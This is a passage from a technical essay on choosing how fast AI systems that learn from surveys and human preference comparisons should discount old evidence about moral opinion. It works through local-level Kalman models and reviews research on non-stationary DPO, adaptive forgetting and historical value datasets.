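The first case treats sampling error as the only disturbance. A typical GSS round has an effective sample of about 1,000, which is an average across many different questions, according to NORC's *Sampling Design & Weighting*. With opinion split evenly, the variance is 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5, in squared percentage points. If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, then

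q = 1.1²/2.5 = 0.48, K = 0.49 and λ = 0.51.

The half-life is about one year. Just before each survey, the old estimate's error and the survey's sampling error both have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the learner gives the old estimate and the new survey almost equal weight.

The second case adds temporary swings with a standard deviation of 5 points, which last for one survey. The total variance of the disturbances is now 25 + 2.5 = 27.5, so

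q = 1.1²/27.5 = 0.044, K = 0.19 and λ = 0.81.

The half-life is 3.3 years. A survey now typically differs from the lasting level by 5.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for the accumulated estimate.

These values apply once the learner has been running for a while. A new learner should start with a higher gain because it has no reliable old estimate. In the case with swings, the second survey should get 51% of the weight, the third 36% and the fourth 29%, after which the gain gradually approaches 19%. If surveys took place only every second year, each would follow two yearly steps of change, and the half-life in the case with swings would rise from 3.3 to 4.7 years.

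A single event can also cause both a lasting step and a temporary swing in the same direction. Muth's result allows for this, as Lang notes, but the formula for λ changes. Even if steps and swings were perfectly correlated, the half-life would rise only from 3.3 to 3.6 years, because the learner should then discount each surprise slightly more.

Sampling error shrinks as the number of respondents grows, but temporary swings in opinion do not. With a million independent ratings a year, the sampling variance would be 0.0025. If sampling error were the only noise, λ would be 0.002 and the learner should discard almost everything older than a year. With 5-point swings added, λ is 0.80 and the half-life is 3.2 years, nearly the same as with 1,000 respondents. So for a system with millions of ratings, temporary swings are almost the only reason in this model to forget slowly.

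More data also can't remove the effects of survey methods. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* found that these effects explained a good part of the differences between polls in Australia's 2004 election campaign. A learner has to estimate this kind of constant bias separately for each source.

Whether a temporary swing counts as a disturbance depends partly on what is being estimated. In *Tracking opinion over time*, Green, Gerber and De Boef (1999) used the Kalman filter, the general method behind the five steps above, to separate sampling error from true changes in Americans' party identification. For that purpose, a real but short-lived shift is something to measure, as it is for a value learner meant to report what people think this month. There is reason to filter it out only if the learner is meant to estimate lasting values.

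### What each choice costs

In the table below, the fast learner has λ = 0.51 and the slow learner has λ = 0.81. If opinion rises steadily, each learner's estimate settles at a fixed distance below it, equal to the slope × λ/(1 − λ). A temporary spike shifts the estimate in proportion to the gain.

| | Fast learner (λ = 0.51) | Slow learner (λ = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of evidence | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
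| Time until evidence has a tenth of its original weight | 3.4 years | 11 years |
| Lag behind a steady trend of 1.1 points a year | 1.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Part of a one-year, 20-point spike in the estimate at once | 9.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Part of the spike still in the estimate five years later | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

The slow learner absorbs less of the spike but keeps it for longer. Each learner's errors over all later years add up to exactly 20 points, as they would for any λ between 0 and 1. Slow forgetting therefore spreads the error from a moral panic over more years without reducing the total.

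Whether spreading the error out is an improvement depends on how harmful large errors are compared with small ones. Muth's criterion squares each error, so an error of 10 points counts as much as 100 errors of 1 point. By this standard, the spike's total squared error is about three times as large for the fast learner as for the slow one. If harm grew in proportion to the error, slow forgetting would do no better on spikes and would still lag further behind trends. Spreading the error could prevent a mistake altogether if an AI system changes its behavior only when the estimate crosses some threshold, such as 50% approval.

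### Steady trends are not random steps

The two cases use Smith's average of 1.1 points a year as the typical size of a random step. But Smith measured trends, in which opinion moves in the same direction year after year. Random steps of 1.1 points mostly cancel out, so after 20 years opinion has typically moved only 1.1 × √20 ≈ 4.9 points, compared with 22 for a steady trend.

Approval of interracial marriage shows how large the mismatch can be. It rose 90 points in 63 years, while random yearly steps of 1.1 points would typically produce a net change of about 9. The steps would have to average more than 11 points a year to make a 90-point change unremarkable, and approval moved far less than that in most years.

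A designer who expects a steady trend can instead choose the λ that minimizes the squared lag plus the noise that remains in the estimate. For a slope b and disturbances with variance σ², the sum is

(b × λ/(1 − λ))² + σ² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

With b = 1.1 and the same 5-point swings, the best λ is about 0.60, and the half-life falls from 3.3 to 1.3 years. Without swings, the best λ is about 0.34, and the half-life is less than eight months. The speed of change and the size of the disturbances are unchanged, so the shorter half-lives come entirely from assuming that next year's change will go in the same direction as this year's.

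Research on machine learning with moving targets has the same two versions of the problem. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) limits how far the target can move at each step but lets it keep moving in one direction. Its error bound has a noise term that grows with the learning rate and a drift term that shrinks with it, and the best learning rate is proportional to the 2/3 power of the ratio of drift to noise. In *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on digital copies of mobile phone networks, the best value of 1 − λ is proportional to the ratio itself, as it is in the local level model when q is small. If opinion began to move twice as fast, the weight of new evidence would double under the *OpenTwin* formula and rise by 59% under the 2/3 power.

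*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) adds a term for a bad starting estimate, which is another reason to learn quickly at first. In all three papers, a learner should forget faster when the target moves more, and forget more slowly when the data are noisier. The papers don't settle how much faster or slower, because that depends on how the target moves.

### Learners that extrapolate

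A learner can avoid the lag by estimating a slope as well as a level. Charles Holt developed a method of this kind in the 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research, according to the review *Exponential smoothing*. Each year the learner adds the old slope to the old level, compares the result with the new survey, and uses the surprise to correct both:

new level = old level + old slope + K × surprise

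new slope = old slope + s × surprise

If opinion keeps rising by 1.1 points a year, the learner's prediction errors average zero and the lag disappears. The learner mispredicts when the trend turns, because it keeps adding the old slope until enough new errors have corrected it.

Robert Brown's version of the method derives both gains from a single λ. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* describes it as critically damped, meaning it responds as fast as possible without swinging back and forth around its target. But even this version overshoots when a trend reverses. Suppose opinion has risen by 1.1 points a year for decades and then falls at the same pace. The table compares the slow learner with a version that also tracks the slope. Both have K = 0.19, and Brown's rule gives s ≈ 0.01. The errors are the estimate minus the true level, without noise.

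| Years after the turn | Error of the slow learner | Error when it also tracks a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +1.4 | +5.9 |
| 10 | +3.6 | +7.0 |
| 20 | +4.6 | +4.9 |
| 25 | +4.7 | +3.6 |

The learner without a slope briefly benefits from its lag, because its estimate was too low and opinion falls back to it. The extrapolating learner is still adding a positive slope 15 years after the turn, and it takes more than 20 years to become the more accurate of the two again. A larger s would shorten this period, but it would also make the learner treat temporary spikes as trends.

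Project Implicit's forecasts for 2021 to 2024, which extrapolated earlier trends, were less accurate by the end of 2024 than a forecast of no change would have been. They were too low by 0.06 for implicit sexuality bias and by 0.11 for explicit race bias, while a forecast of no change from the same starting points would have missed by only 0.02 and 0.03. However, extrapolation had worked well for years before 2020. Whether extrapolating helps depends on how often moral trends change direction, and there are too few complete records to estimate that rate.

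### Swings that last for years

In the model, a disturbance is gone by the next survey. Alarm about drugs in 1989 roughly fits this at yearly intervals, because a half-life of four or five months leaves less than a fifth of it after a year. It does not fit at all at monthly intervals, because about 85% of the alarm would remain from one month to the next, and a learner with monthly results would take most of it for lasting change. A learner with more frequent data therefore needs a model of how swings fade, or it will follow those swings more closely than it would with annual surveys.

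The problem is worse for swings as slow as the rise and fall in support for the death penalty, whose half-life was about 13 years. Suppose temporary swings again have a standard deviation of 5 points but fade at that pace. They would change by about 1.6 points from one year to the next, more than the lasting steps of 1.1 points. A learner that fitted the local level model to the yearly changes would treat nearly all of this temporary movement as lasting. It would estimate q at about 1.5 and set λ to about 0.31, which gives a half-life of seven months.

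Swings of the same size thus give λ = 0.81 if they last one year and about 0.31 if they last decades. The longer the swings last, the faster the learner forgets and the more completely it follows them. A designer who wanted to filter out temporary swings would want the opposite.

Shephard includes a more general model in which disturbances can carry over from year to year. But the learner then needs an estimate of how persistent those disturbances are, and recent data provide little evidence about that. A permanent 10-point rise and one that fades with a half-life of 13 years would take 11 years to differ by 4.4 points, the smallest difference that two GSS surveys can reliably detect. By then, ordinary lasting steps would typically have moved opinion by another 3.6 points, which could hide the difference.

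This difficulty is partly one of principle. Cochrane (1991) proved in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* that for any series without a permanent component, there is a series with one that looks almost identical in any finite record, and vice versa. The two differ in how much of an unexpected change today will remain in the infinitely distant future, which no finite record contains. *Near Observational Equivalence and Persistence in GNP* reaches the same conclusion and warns that routinely choosing the simplest adequate model hides the problem. Such a choice can rule out slow reversals before anyone has tested for them. The automatic selection of an ARIMA(0,1,1) model for attitudes to transgender people is open to this objection.

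Cochrane handles this by adding an assumption, for example that any temporary swing fades within 20 years. A value learner doesn't need to determine whether a change will last forever, because treating a change that lasts a century as permanent does little harm. The damaging swings are those that take ten to sixty years to reverse, and even the longest polling series contain only one or two of these per topic.

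Fading may not happen at a single speed either. Byers, Davidson and Peel (2005), in *The Long Memory Model of Political Support*, analyzed monthly polls on Britain's Conservative and Labour parties going back to 1948. They found that the effects of events on party support fade quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With their estimate for the Gallup series, an effect halves in about four months but takes more than three years to halve again. About 18% remains after ten years, on the log-odds scale they used.

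They explain this by differences in how long an event affects people. Each person's reaction fades exponentially, over weeks for floating voters and over years for committed ones. The average effect falls quickly while floating voters' reactions fade, then slowly as committed voters account for more of what remains. No single value of λ would make an exponential forgetting rule match this pattern. A learner could combine several estimates with different λs, but it would still need data to set their weights.

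Moral attitudes may behave differently from party support. Byers and colleagues also estimated lower persistence in the polls after 1995, and could not explain why. But the same mechanism could operate wherever people differ in how firmly they hold their views, and a panic that seems to be over after a year could leave a small effect for decades.

### One rate for many topics

*Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) shows that Brown's smoothing methods are optimal only for a limited class of processes, and that people who use them tacitly assume their data belong to it. Applying one λ to every moral question also assumes that q is the same for all of them. The table shows the best half-life for different combinations of lasting steps and one-year swings. Every entry includes sampling error from 1,000 respondents.

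| Typical lasting step per year | No swings | 5-point swings | 10-point swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (Davis's median item) | 3.7 years | 12 years | 23 years |
| 1.1 points (Smith's average trend) | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 2.5 points (faster than 94% of Smith's linear series) | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

The best half-life can therefore differ by a factor of almost 50 between topics, but a wrong choice increases the typical error by a much smaller factor. On a question with no temporary swings, the slow learner's typical error would be 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for the fast learner. On a question with 5-point swings, the fast learner's would be 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 for the slow learner. These figures assume random steps, and a steady trend would add the lags given earlier.

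Signal-to-noise ratios can also change over time. Lasting steps may be larger in a decade of major court rulings than in a quiet one. Shephard's method lets q vary by running a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, each with a different history of q, and favoring those that predict new data best. It was designed for inflation, where quarterly figures go back decades. A moral question asked annually, with only 25 results, provides little data for comparing the filters, so the method would probably need data from many questions at once.

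### What the evidence fixes and what it leaves to assumption

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | 2.5 | Follows from the number of interviews, with NORC's estimate of the effect of its sampling design |
| Typical lasting step | 1.1 points a year | The average speed is measured, but using it as the size of a random step is an assumption |
| Typical temporary swing | 5 points | Assumed |
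| Duration of swings | One survey | Roughly right for short panics in annual data, wrong for slow swings |
| Constant q | Same for all years and topics | Assumed, and contradicted by the different speeds of different questions |
| Measure of cost | Squared error | Chosen by the designer |

Even the measured speed depends on which series are averaged. If the series without a trend are included, Smith's average falls to about 0.45 points a year, and with 5-point swings the half-life rises from 3.3 to about 8 years. A designer who doesn't know in advance which questions will develop a trend has good reason to prefer the lower speed.

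The evidence is weakest for the size of the swings. By the rule of thumb, once swings are much larger than sampling error, the half-life grows almost in proportion to their size. Swings of 2 points would give a half-life of 1.6 years, and swings of 10 points would give 6.4 years. The 12-point rises in support for legal homosexual relations in 1989 and for Black Lives Matter in 2020 attracted attention because they were unusually large, so they don't show what happens in a typical year. A better estimate would require frequent surveys on many moral questions, chosen before anyone knew which would swing.

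## Whether the calibration fits systems that learn from human feedback

The half-lives of one to three years calculated so far assume a learner that averages one survey a year. AI systems that learn from human feedback usually work from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A large system may collect thousands of these choices a day. Researchers have built learners that discount old feedback, but the two methods described below have been tested only on simulated changes of preference, and neither takes its forgetting rate from measured opinion. A designer could convert the survey-based rate for use in such a system, but the conversion is easy to get wrong, and several objections remain even if it is done correctly.

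### Discounting old comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without first building a separate model of what people like. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward score, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the language model so that the rewards implied by its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Standard DPO gives a choice made three years ago the same weight as one made today.

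Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed a non-stationary version that multiplies each comparison's share of the training loss by λ^k, where k is its age in time steps. (They write the factor as γ.) For a single pair of answers, this amounts to the exponential average used for surveys. Suppose 60 of 100 people preferred A in the previous step and 40 of 100 prefer it now. With λ = 0.5, the model learns that people prefer A

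(0.5 × 60 + 40)/(0.5 × 100 + 100) ≈ 47% of the time.

Son and colleagues chose λ in three ways:

- In their theory, λ = 1 − √(B/(d × T)). Here T is the number of time steps, d is the number of parameters in a simplified model, and B is the total distance those parameters can move, which the theory assumes is known.
- In most of their experiments with a language model, they fixed λ at 0.95.
- In the remaining experiments, they calculated λ from the date at which they had made the simulated preferences change. A change at step 81 of 100 gives λ ≈ 0.76, which leaves comparisons from before the change with less than 1% of the newest ones' weight.

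A designer working with real opinion would not know in advance when it will change. B is also hard to obtain from surveys, because it measures movement in a model's parameters, not in percentage points. Even if it could be converted, it would still add up movement in every direction. Suppose opinion rises by 1.1 points a year for 20 years, a total of 22 points. A single 20-point panic that comes and goes in that time raises the total to about 60. The formula would then increase the weight of new evidence by about 65%, whereas a learner meant to filter out panics should reduce it. The formula suits Son and colleagues' purpose, which is to match current preferences, however long they last.

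Their experiment closest to real opinion used survey answers from several countries. They simulated gradual change by shifting from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over the middle third of 100 time steps. After training with λ = 0.95, the model ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for standard DPO. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points, so opinion moved by at least 0.6 points per step. That would be an ordinary speed for a moral trend if a step were a year, but it would be at least 7 points a year if a step were a month. The experiment cannot show which λ suits real opinion because its steps have no calendar length.

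None of the simulated changes reversed, so the tests could penalize a learner for forgetting too slowly but not for adopting the values of a moral panic. In a simpler simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for any λ from 0.5 to 0.97, which corresponds to half-lives from 1 to 23 steps. The choice of λ probably mattered so little because preferences stayed constant for the last third of the simulation, which gave the learner plenty of consistent recent data.

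Son and colleagues also found that discounting did no harm when preferences were stable, and they suggest using it even when nobody knows whether preferences are drifting. That advice is reasonable if errors are independent from one comparison to the next. With 100 comparisons per step and λ = 0.95, the training data still have the same total weight as 2,000 new comparisons. That is enough to average out independent errors, but not the errors caused by a moral panic, which many comparisons would share.

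### Simulated users who reverse their preferences

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated much more drastic changes. Their system learns which of several AI-written responses a particular user will rate highest. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. After the initial training, they reversed the ratings of 25%, 50% or 75% of users, so a response rated 85 would now get 16.

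In a gradual version, 75% of users reversed their ratings over three training epochs, which are passes through the recorded interactions. Three epochs contain about 11,000 interactions, or seven per user. If 80% of people answered yes to a yes/no moral question and 75% of each side switched, the share answering yes would fall to 35%. At the average speed of the steady GSS trends, that 45-point fall would take about 41 years. On same-sex marriage, one of the fastest-moving moral issues on record, only about 5% of people switched for good during a four-year panel.

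Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy chose abrupt reversals as a stress test. They are right that tastes can change quickly, since someone who wanted short answers last week may want detailed ones today. Their test leaves out preferences that keep drifting at a constant rate, which they call unrealistic because preferences settle down after a transition. That may be true of individuals, whose survey answers mostly return to a stable baseline, but it isn't true of populations. Approval of interracial marriage rose for 63 years, partly because newer generations replaced older ones.

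Their main finding is that a learner should not forget everything at the same rate. A user who starts to prefer longer answers may care about accuracy as much as before, so uniform forgetting discards knowledge that is still correct. PEARL tracks its confidence about each feature of users and responses. When a prediction misses by more than is usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence in only the features involved, which makes it try more alternatives. The table shows the average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, after half of the users had reversed their preferences.

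| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Same method without forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform forgetting, λ = 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| Uniform forgetting, λ = 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Sliding window, best of three lengths | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Uniform forgetting did no better than not forgetting at all, but the rates tested were very fast. With λ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 interactions, about 2% of an epoch, so the system would lose much of its confidence before most users returned. These rates applied only to confidence. Every method in the comparison retrained on at most the latest 2,000 observations, so even PEARL forgot old ratings uniformly. The experiment is good evidence for forgetting by topic, but it provides little evidence on whether a half-life of several years would work for moral opinion.

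A designer could apply the same idea to moral questions by giving each topic its own λ, so that a shift in attitudes to the death penalty would not make the learner discount old evidence about free speech. But PEARL reacts to surprise, and the start of a panic is as surprising as the start of a lasting change.

### Forgetting without a forgetting factor

Developers often train a model on new preferences without the old comparisons. The model then has no explicit λ, but the later training can still overwrite what it learned before. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by training a language model with DPO on one objective, such as helpfulness, then on a second, such as harmlessness, and testing it on both after each stage.

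The margin in the table measures how much more strongly the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before any of this training. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin is positive, and 50% means no overall change from the original model.

| Objective trained first, then second (dataset) | Margin on the first objective before → after the second stage | Accuracy on the first objective |
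|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66% → 55% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67% → 61% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66% → 57% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86% → 80% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67% → 57% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.1 → 16.9 | 96% → 96% |
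| Instruction-following, then honesty (UltraFeedback) | 8.2 → 15.1 | 85% → 88% |
| Honesty, then instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 5.3 → 13.1 | 82% → 84% |

If we read the change in margin as a forgetting factor for the whole second stage, the factor ranges from 0.31 to about 2.5. A value above 1 means that the later training strengthened the earlier preference, which a forgetting factor cannot represent. Even for the same two objectives from the same dataset, the factor was 0.31 when they were trained in one order and 0.76 in the other.

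The loss also varied within an objective. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs gained margin, while the pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most. A developer could not have predicted the losses by checking whether the updates for the two objectives pointed in opposite directions, because they were almost exactly at right angles in all eight cases.

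Bhandari and colleagues trained a single model, with about 8 billion parameters, on different objectives in turn rather than on one opinion as it drifted. Still, their results give developers a reason not to assume that a nominal λ describes what a neural network forgets. Keeping old comparisons in the training set with explicit weights, as Son and colleagues do, gives a developer more control. But new comparisons on one topic can still shift the model's answers on another, because the model shares its parameters across topics. The developer could check for this by setting aside some comparisons from each past year and testing the model on them after every update.

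### From calendar time to training steps

A forgetting factor per year becomes a factor per update by taking a root. With n updates a year, each update needs

λ(update) = λ(year)^(1/n).

| λ per year | Half-life | Per monthly update | Per weekly update | Per daily update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 3.3 years | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.9994 |
| 0.51 | 1.0 years | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.9982 |

Small differences in these numbers matter a lot. Son and colleagues used 0.95, which gives a half-life of 13.5 steps, or about 13 years, 13 months or 13 weeks, depending on the length of a step. With monthly steps, that happens to be close to the half-life of the fast survey learner, whose only disturbance was sampling error.

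Discounting after every comparison is riskier. A system with a million comparisons a day would need a λ about six parts in ten billion below 1. Common 32-bit arithmetic would round that λ to exactly 1, so the system would never forget. Doubling the number of comparisons a day would also halve the half-life with the same λ. It is safer to store the date of each comparison and calculate its weight as 0.81 raised to its age in years.

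Even when comparisons are dated, growth in the number of users can shorten a learner's memory. If the number of comparisons doubles every year, each of last year's comparisons has 0.81 times the weight of one from this year, but there are half as many, so their total weight is 0.405 times this year's. The half-life of the estimate falls from 3.3 years to about nine months. The developer can avoid this by averaging the comparisons within each month and then discounting the monthly averages.

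The conversion preserves the half-life, but a panic that lasts several months can still look like lasting change if the developer recalculates λ from monthly data.

### Learners that adjust their own rate

A learner could also estimate how fast opinion is changing and set λ accordingly. People seem to do something like this in simple tasks. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle for points. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better color switched every 30 or 40 trials and was correct 80% of the time. Participants gave recent outcomes more weight in the volatile phase. Their learning rates were close to those of a statistical model that estimated how quickly the odds were changing and learned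 faster when they were changing quickly.

Later evidence is mixed. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant effect of volatility in one analysis, possibly because the two phases of the Behrens design have different numbers of trials. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the experimental evidence equivocal. But for a designer, the statistical argument matters more than whether people follow it. That argument is sound as long as the learner can tell real change from noise.

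*A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) turned the idea into a simple algorithm, the volatile Kalman filter. It corrects its estimate after every surprise, as the local level model does, and a second rule of the same kind corrects its estimate of volatility. Their next paper, *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (2021), showed that a learner that treats noise as known and constant mistakes an increase in noise for an increase in volatility, so it forgets faster when it should forget more slowly.

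The survey figures show how large this mistake can be. Suppose lasting steps are 1.1 points a year and temporary swings are 5 points, which makes the best λ 0.81. A learner that assumes sampling error is the only noise would see yearly changes with a variance of about 56. It would attribute 5 of this to sampling and treat the other 51 as lasting change. It would then set λ to about 0.04 and discard nearly everything older than a year.

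People may make the same mistake. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, participants raised one of their learning rates in response to noise as well as volatility, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

A learner that estimates both quantities can use the order of the outcomes to tell them apart, and did so in Piray and Daw's simulations. But it also treated an abrupt surprise after a calm period as a sign of volatility, and learned faster from what came next. This fits an experiment with rats that had learned that a tone predicts a shock, in which a few tones without a shock sped up their later learning. For a learner of moral opinion, the start of a panic after quiet years would be much like that surprise, so the learner would begin to discount old evidence just when that evidence could steady its estimate.

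Slow swings are even harder for an adaptive rate to handle. Support for the death penalty moved in one direction for 28 years, so consecutive surveys resembled each other, as they do during lasting change. Behrens and colleagues' volunteers went through several reversals in an hour or so, while a learner of moral opinion may see one in a lifetime. An adaptive rate can therefore help with disturbances that come and go between updates, but no method can estimate from a record with one reversal how often opinion reverses over decades.

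### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend the record with historical texts from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two language models on that century's writing to stand in for people of the time. They asked the models thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarized the answers as scores on 19 dimensions. Other researchers can then test whether a learner follows the changes from century to century or predicts later ones.

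Qiu and colleagues compared learners that follow each century's values in turn with learners that extrapolate from earlier changes. Neither approach was consistently better. When trained with DPO, the learners that only followed scored highest on both the following and the prediction tests, though by small margins. They call the results exploratory.

The time steps are much too long for setting a forgetting rate. The whole rise and fall in support for the death penalty would fit inside one step. With λ = 0.81 per year, evidence from one century earlier keeps less than a billionth of its weight. Even with a half-life of 23 years, the longest in the earlier table of half-lives by topic, it keeps only about 5%.

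The texts also give an uneven picture of past opinion. Nearly all are in English, and about two thirds of the material by length comes from a collection of legal documents. Laws can outlast the opinions that produced them by decades. People who could not write or publish are barely represented. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that cultural diversity is low and that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited degree. A designer can therefore use the dataset to see that values have moved a long way over centuries, but not to estimate how many decades a typical swing lasts.

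### Users are not survey respondents

People who rate AI answers differ from a random sample of the public, and they answer different questions. A user may rate an answer highly because it was clear, not because they agreed with its moral stance. PRISM's participants also stated how much they cared about eight qualities of an answer. If these statements reflect how people rate, users who said they cared more about a quality should be harder to predict after their ratings are reversed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found weak correlations in this direction for helpfulness, fluency, factuality, diversity and safety. The correlation for "values" was slightly negative, which they interpret as a sign that people were describing how they would like to be. The test is indirect, and even the strongest correlation, 0.18, explains only about 3% of the differences between users.

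The best reply is that a speed measured in one group can hold in another even if their opinions differ. Up to 2020, the attitudes of Project Implicit's volunteers, who are younger and more educated than the public, changed about as fast as those of respondents in representative surveys. A developer can also check the speed directly by showing users the same moral comparisons, worded the same way, every year. The developer would have to reweight the answers as the mix of users changes, or the new mix would look like a shift in opinion. A lasting trend of one percentage point a year would take about four years to show in a sample of 1,000, and until then survey speeds are a sensible starting point. They should apply only to moral feedback, because there is no reason to think tastes in length or style change at the same pace.

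### The evidence is mostly American and recent

Most of the measured speeds come from the United States since the 1970s. In other countries, some implicit attitudes moved at a different pace or in the opposite direction. A society with censorship or sudden regime change could also have a different pattern of swings.

American data can supply a first guess at λ for other countries, which designers can replace as local surveys accumulate. λ depends only on the ratio of lasting steps to temporary swings, so the same λ would suit a country where both are larger by the same factor. In the local level model, a moderately wrong λ also does limited damage.

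This reply doesn't cover swings that last for decades, because the error then comes from the model itself rather than a slightly wrong λ. Developers can at least keep old comparisons after their weight becomes negligible. If an old view returned, they could raise λ to recover the evidence for it.

### AI systems may move the opinions they learn

Survey trends up to about 2020 come from a period when people rarely discussed moral questions with machines. Qiu and colleagues point to experiments in which opinionated language models changed users' views, and warn that AI systems trained on present opinion could reinforce it. One of their tests simulates this feedback loop by training the stand-ins for historical people on the AI's output. Because the simulation assumes this influence, it can't show how strong the influence is in reality.

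A small calculation shows how the influence would affect the forgetting rate. Suppose opinion would rise by b points a year on its own, but each year people also close a share c of the gap between their view and the AI's estimate. Because the estimate lags behind, it holds opinion back, and the actual speed is

b/(1 + c × λ/(1 − λ)).

With b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, opinion rises by 1.0 points a year if λ = 0.51, but by only 0.77 if λ = 0.81. A developer who measured the slower trend would choose a higher λ, which would slow the rise further. If the developer kept recalculating λ in the local level model with 5-point swings, opinion would end up rising by about 0.6 points a year and the half-life would grow from 3.3 to 6 years. Each new measurement would seem to confirm the slower rate. The value of c is invented, and a persuasive AI that took up new views early could speed up change instead.

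One defense of the calibration is that the speeds measured in surveys already reflect the influence of newspapers, television and social media. But those media did not estimate the public's values by a fixed formula and repeat the result to a large share of the public. A stronger defense is that developers can measure the AI's influence. They could randomly vary what the AI tells consenting users about moral questions and compare their later answers, or follow people who seldom use AI as a reference group. The second method is weaker because these people differ from frequent users in other ways and may still pick up the AI's views from friends who use it.

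### Lasting views can be wrong

In 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. A learner with a perfectly chosen λ would have estimated this accurately, and an AI system that acted on the estimate would have treated a lasting prejudice as a value to respect. Filtering out fads and panics makes an estimate of opinion more stable without making the opinion more justified. It can also delay improvement, because a learner that forgets slowly takes years to register a new and better view.

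Qiu and colleagues share this concern. They argue that merely following opinion tends to reinforce the status quo, and they want AI systems to learn how moral progress happens and anticipate it. But their tests measure progress by how closely a learner's values match those of later centuries. By that measure, any change that lasts counts as progress, including a lasting decline in tolerance. They describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, and it does not favor particular values. But it still relies on the assumption that later values are better, which historical text cannot establish.

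The best defense of a forgetting rate is the more modest claim that a well-chosen λ gives an AI system more accurate knowledge of what people think. A system that serves the public needs that knowledge, even if it should not always act on it. Whether it should follow the majority on a given question is a separate decision. Its developers could, for example, protect certain rights regardless of the estimate, or have the system present a disputed question as open. They would have to defend those choices with moral arguments, because they cannot infer from the speed of past opinion change which views deserve protection.
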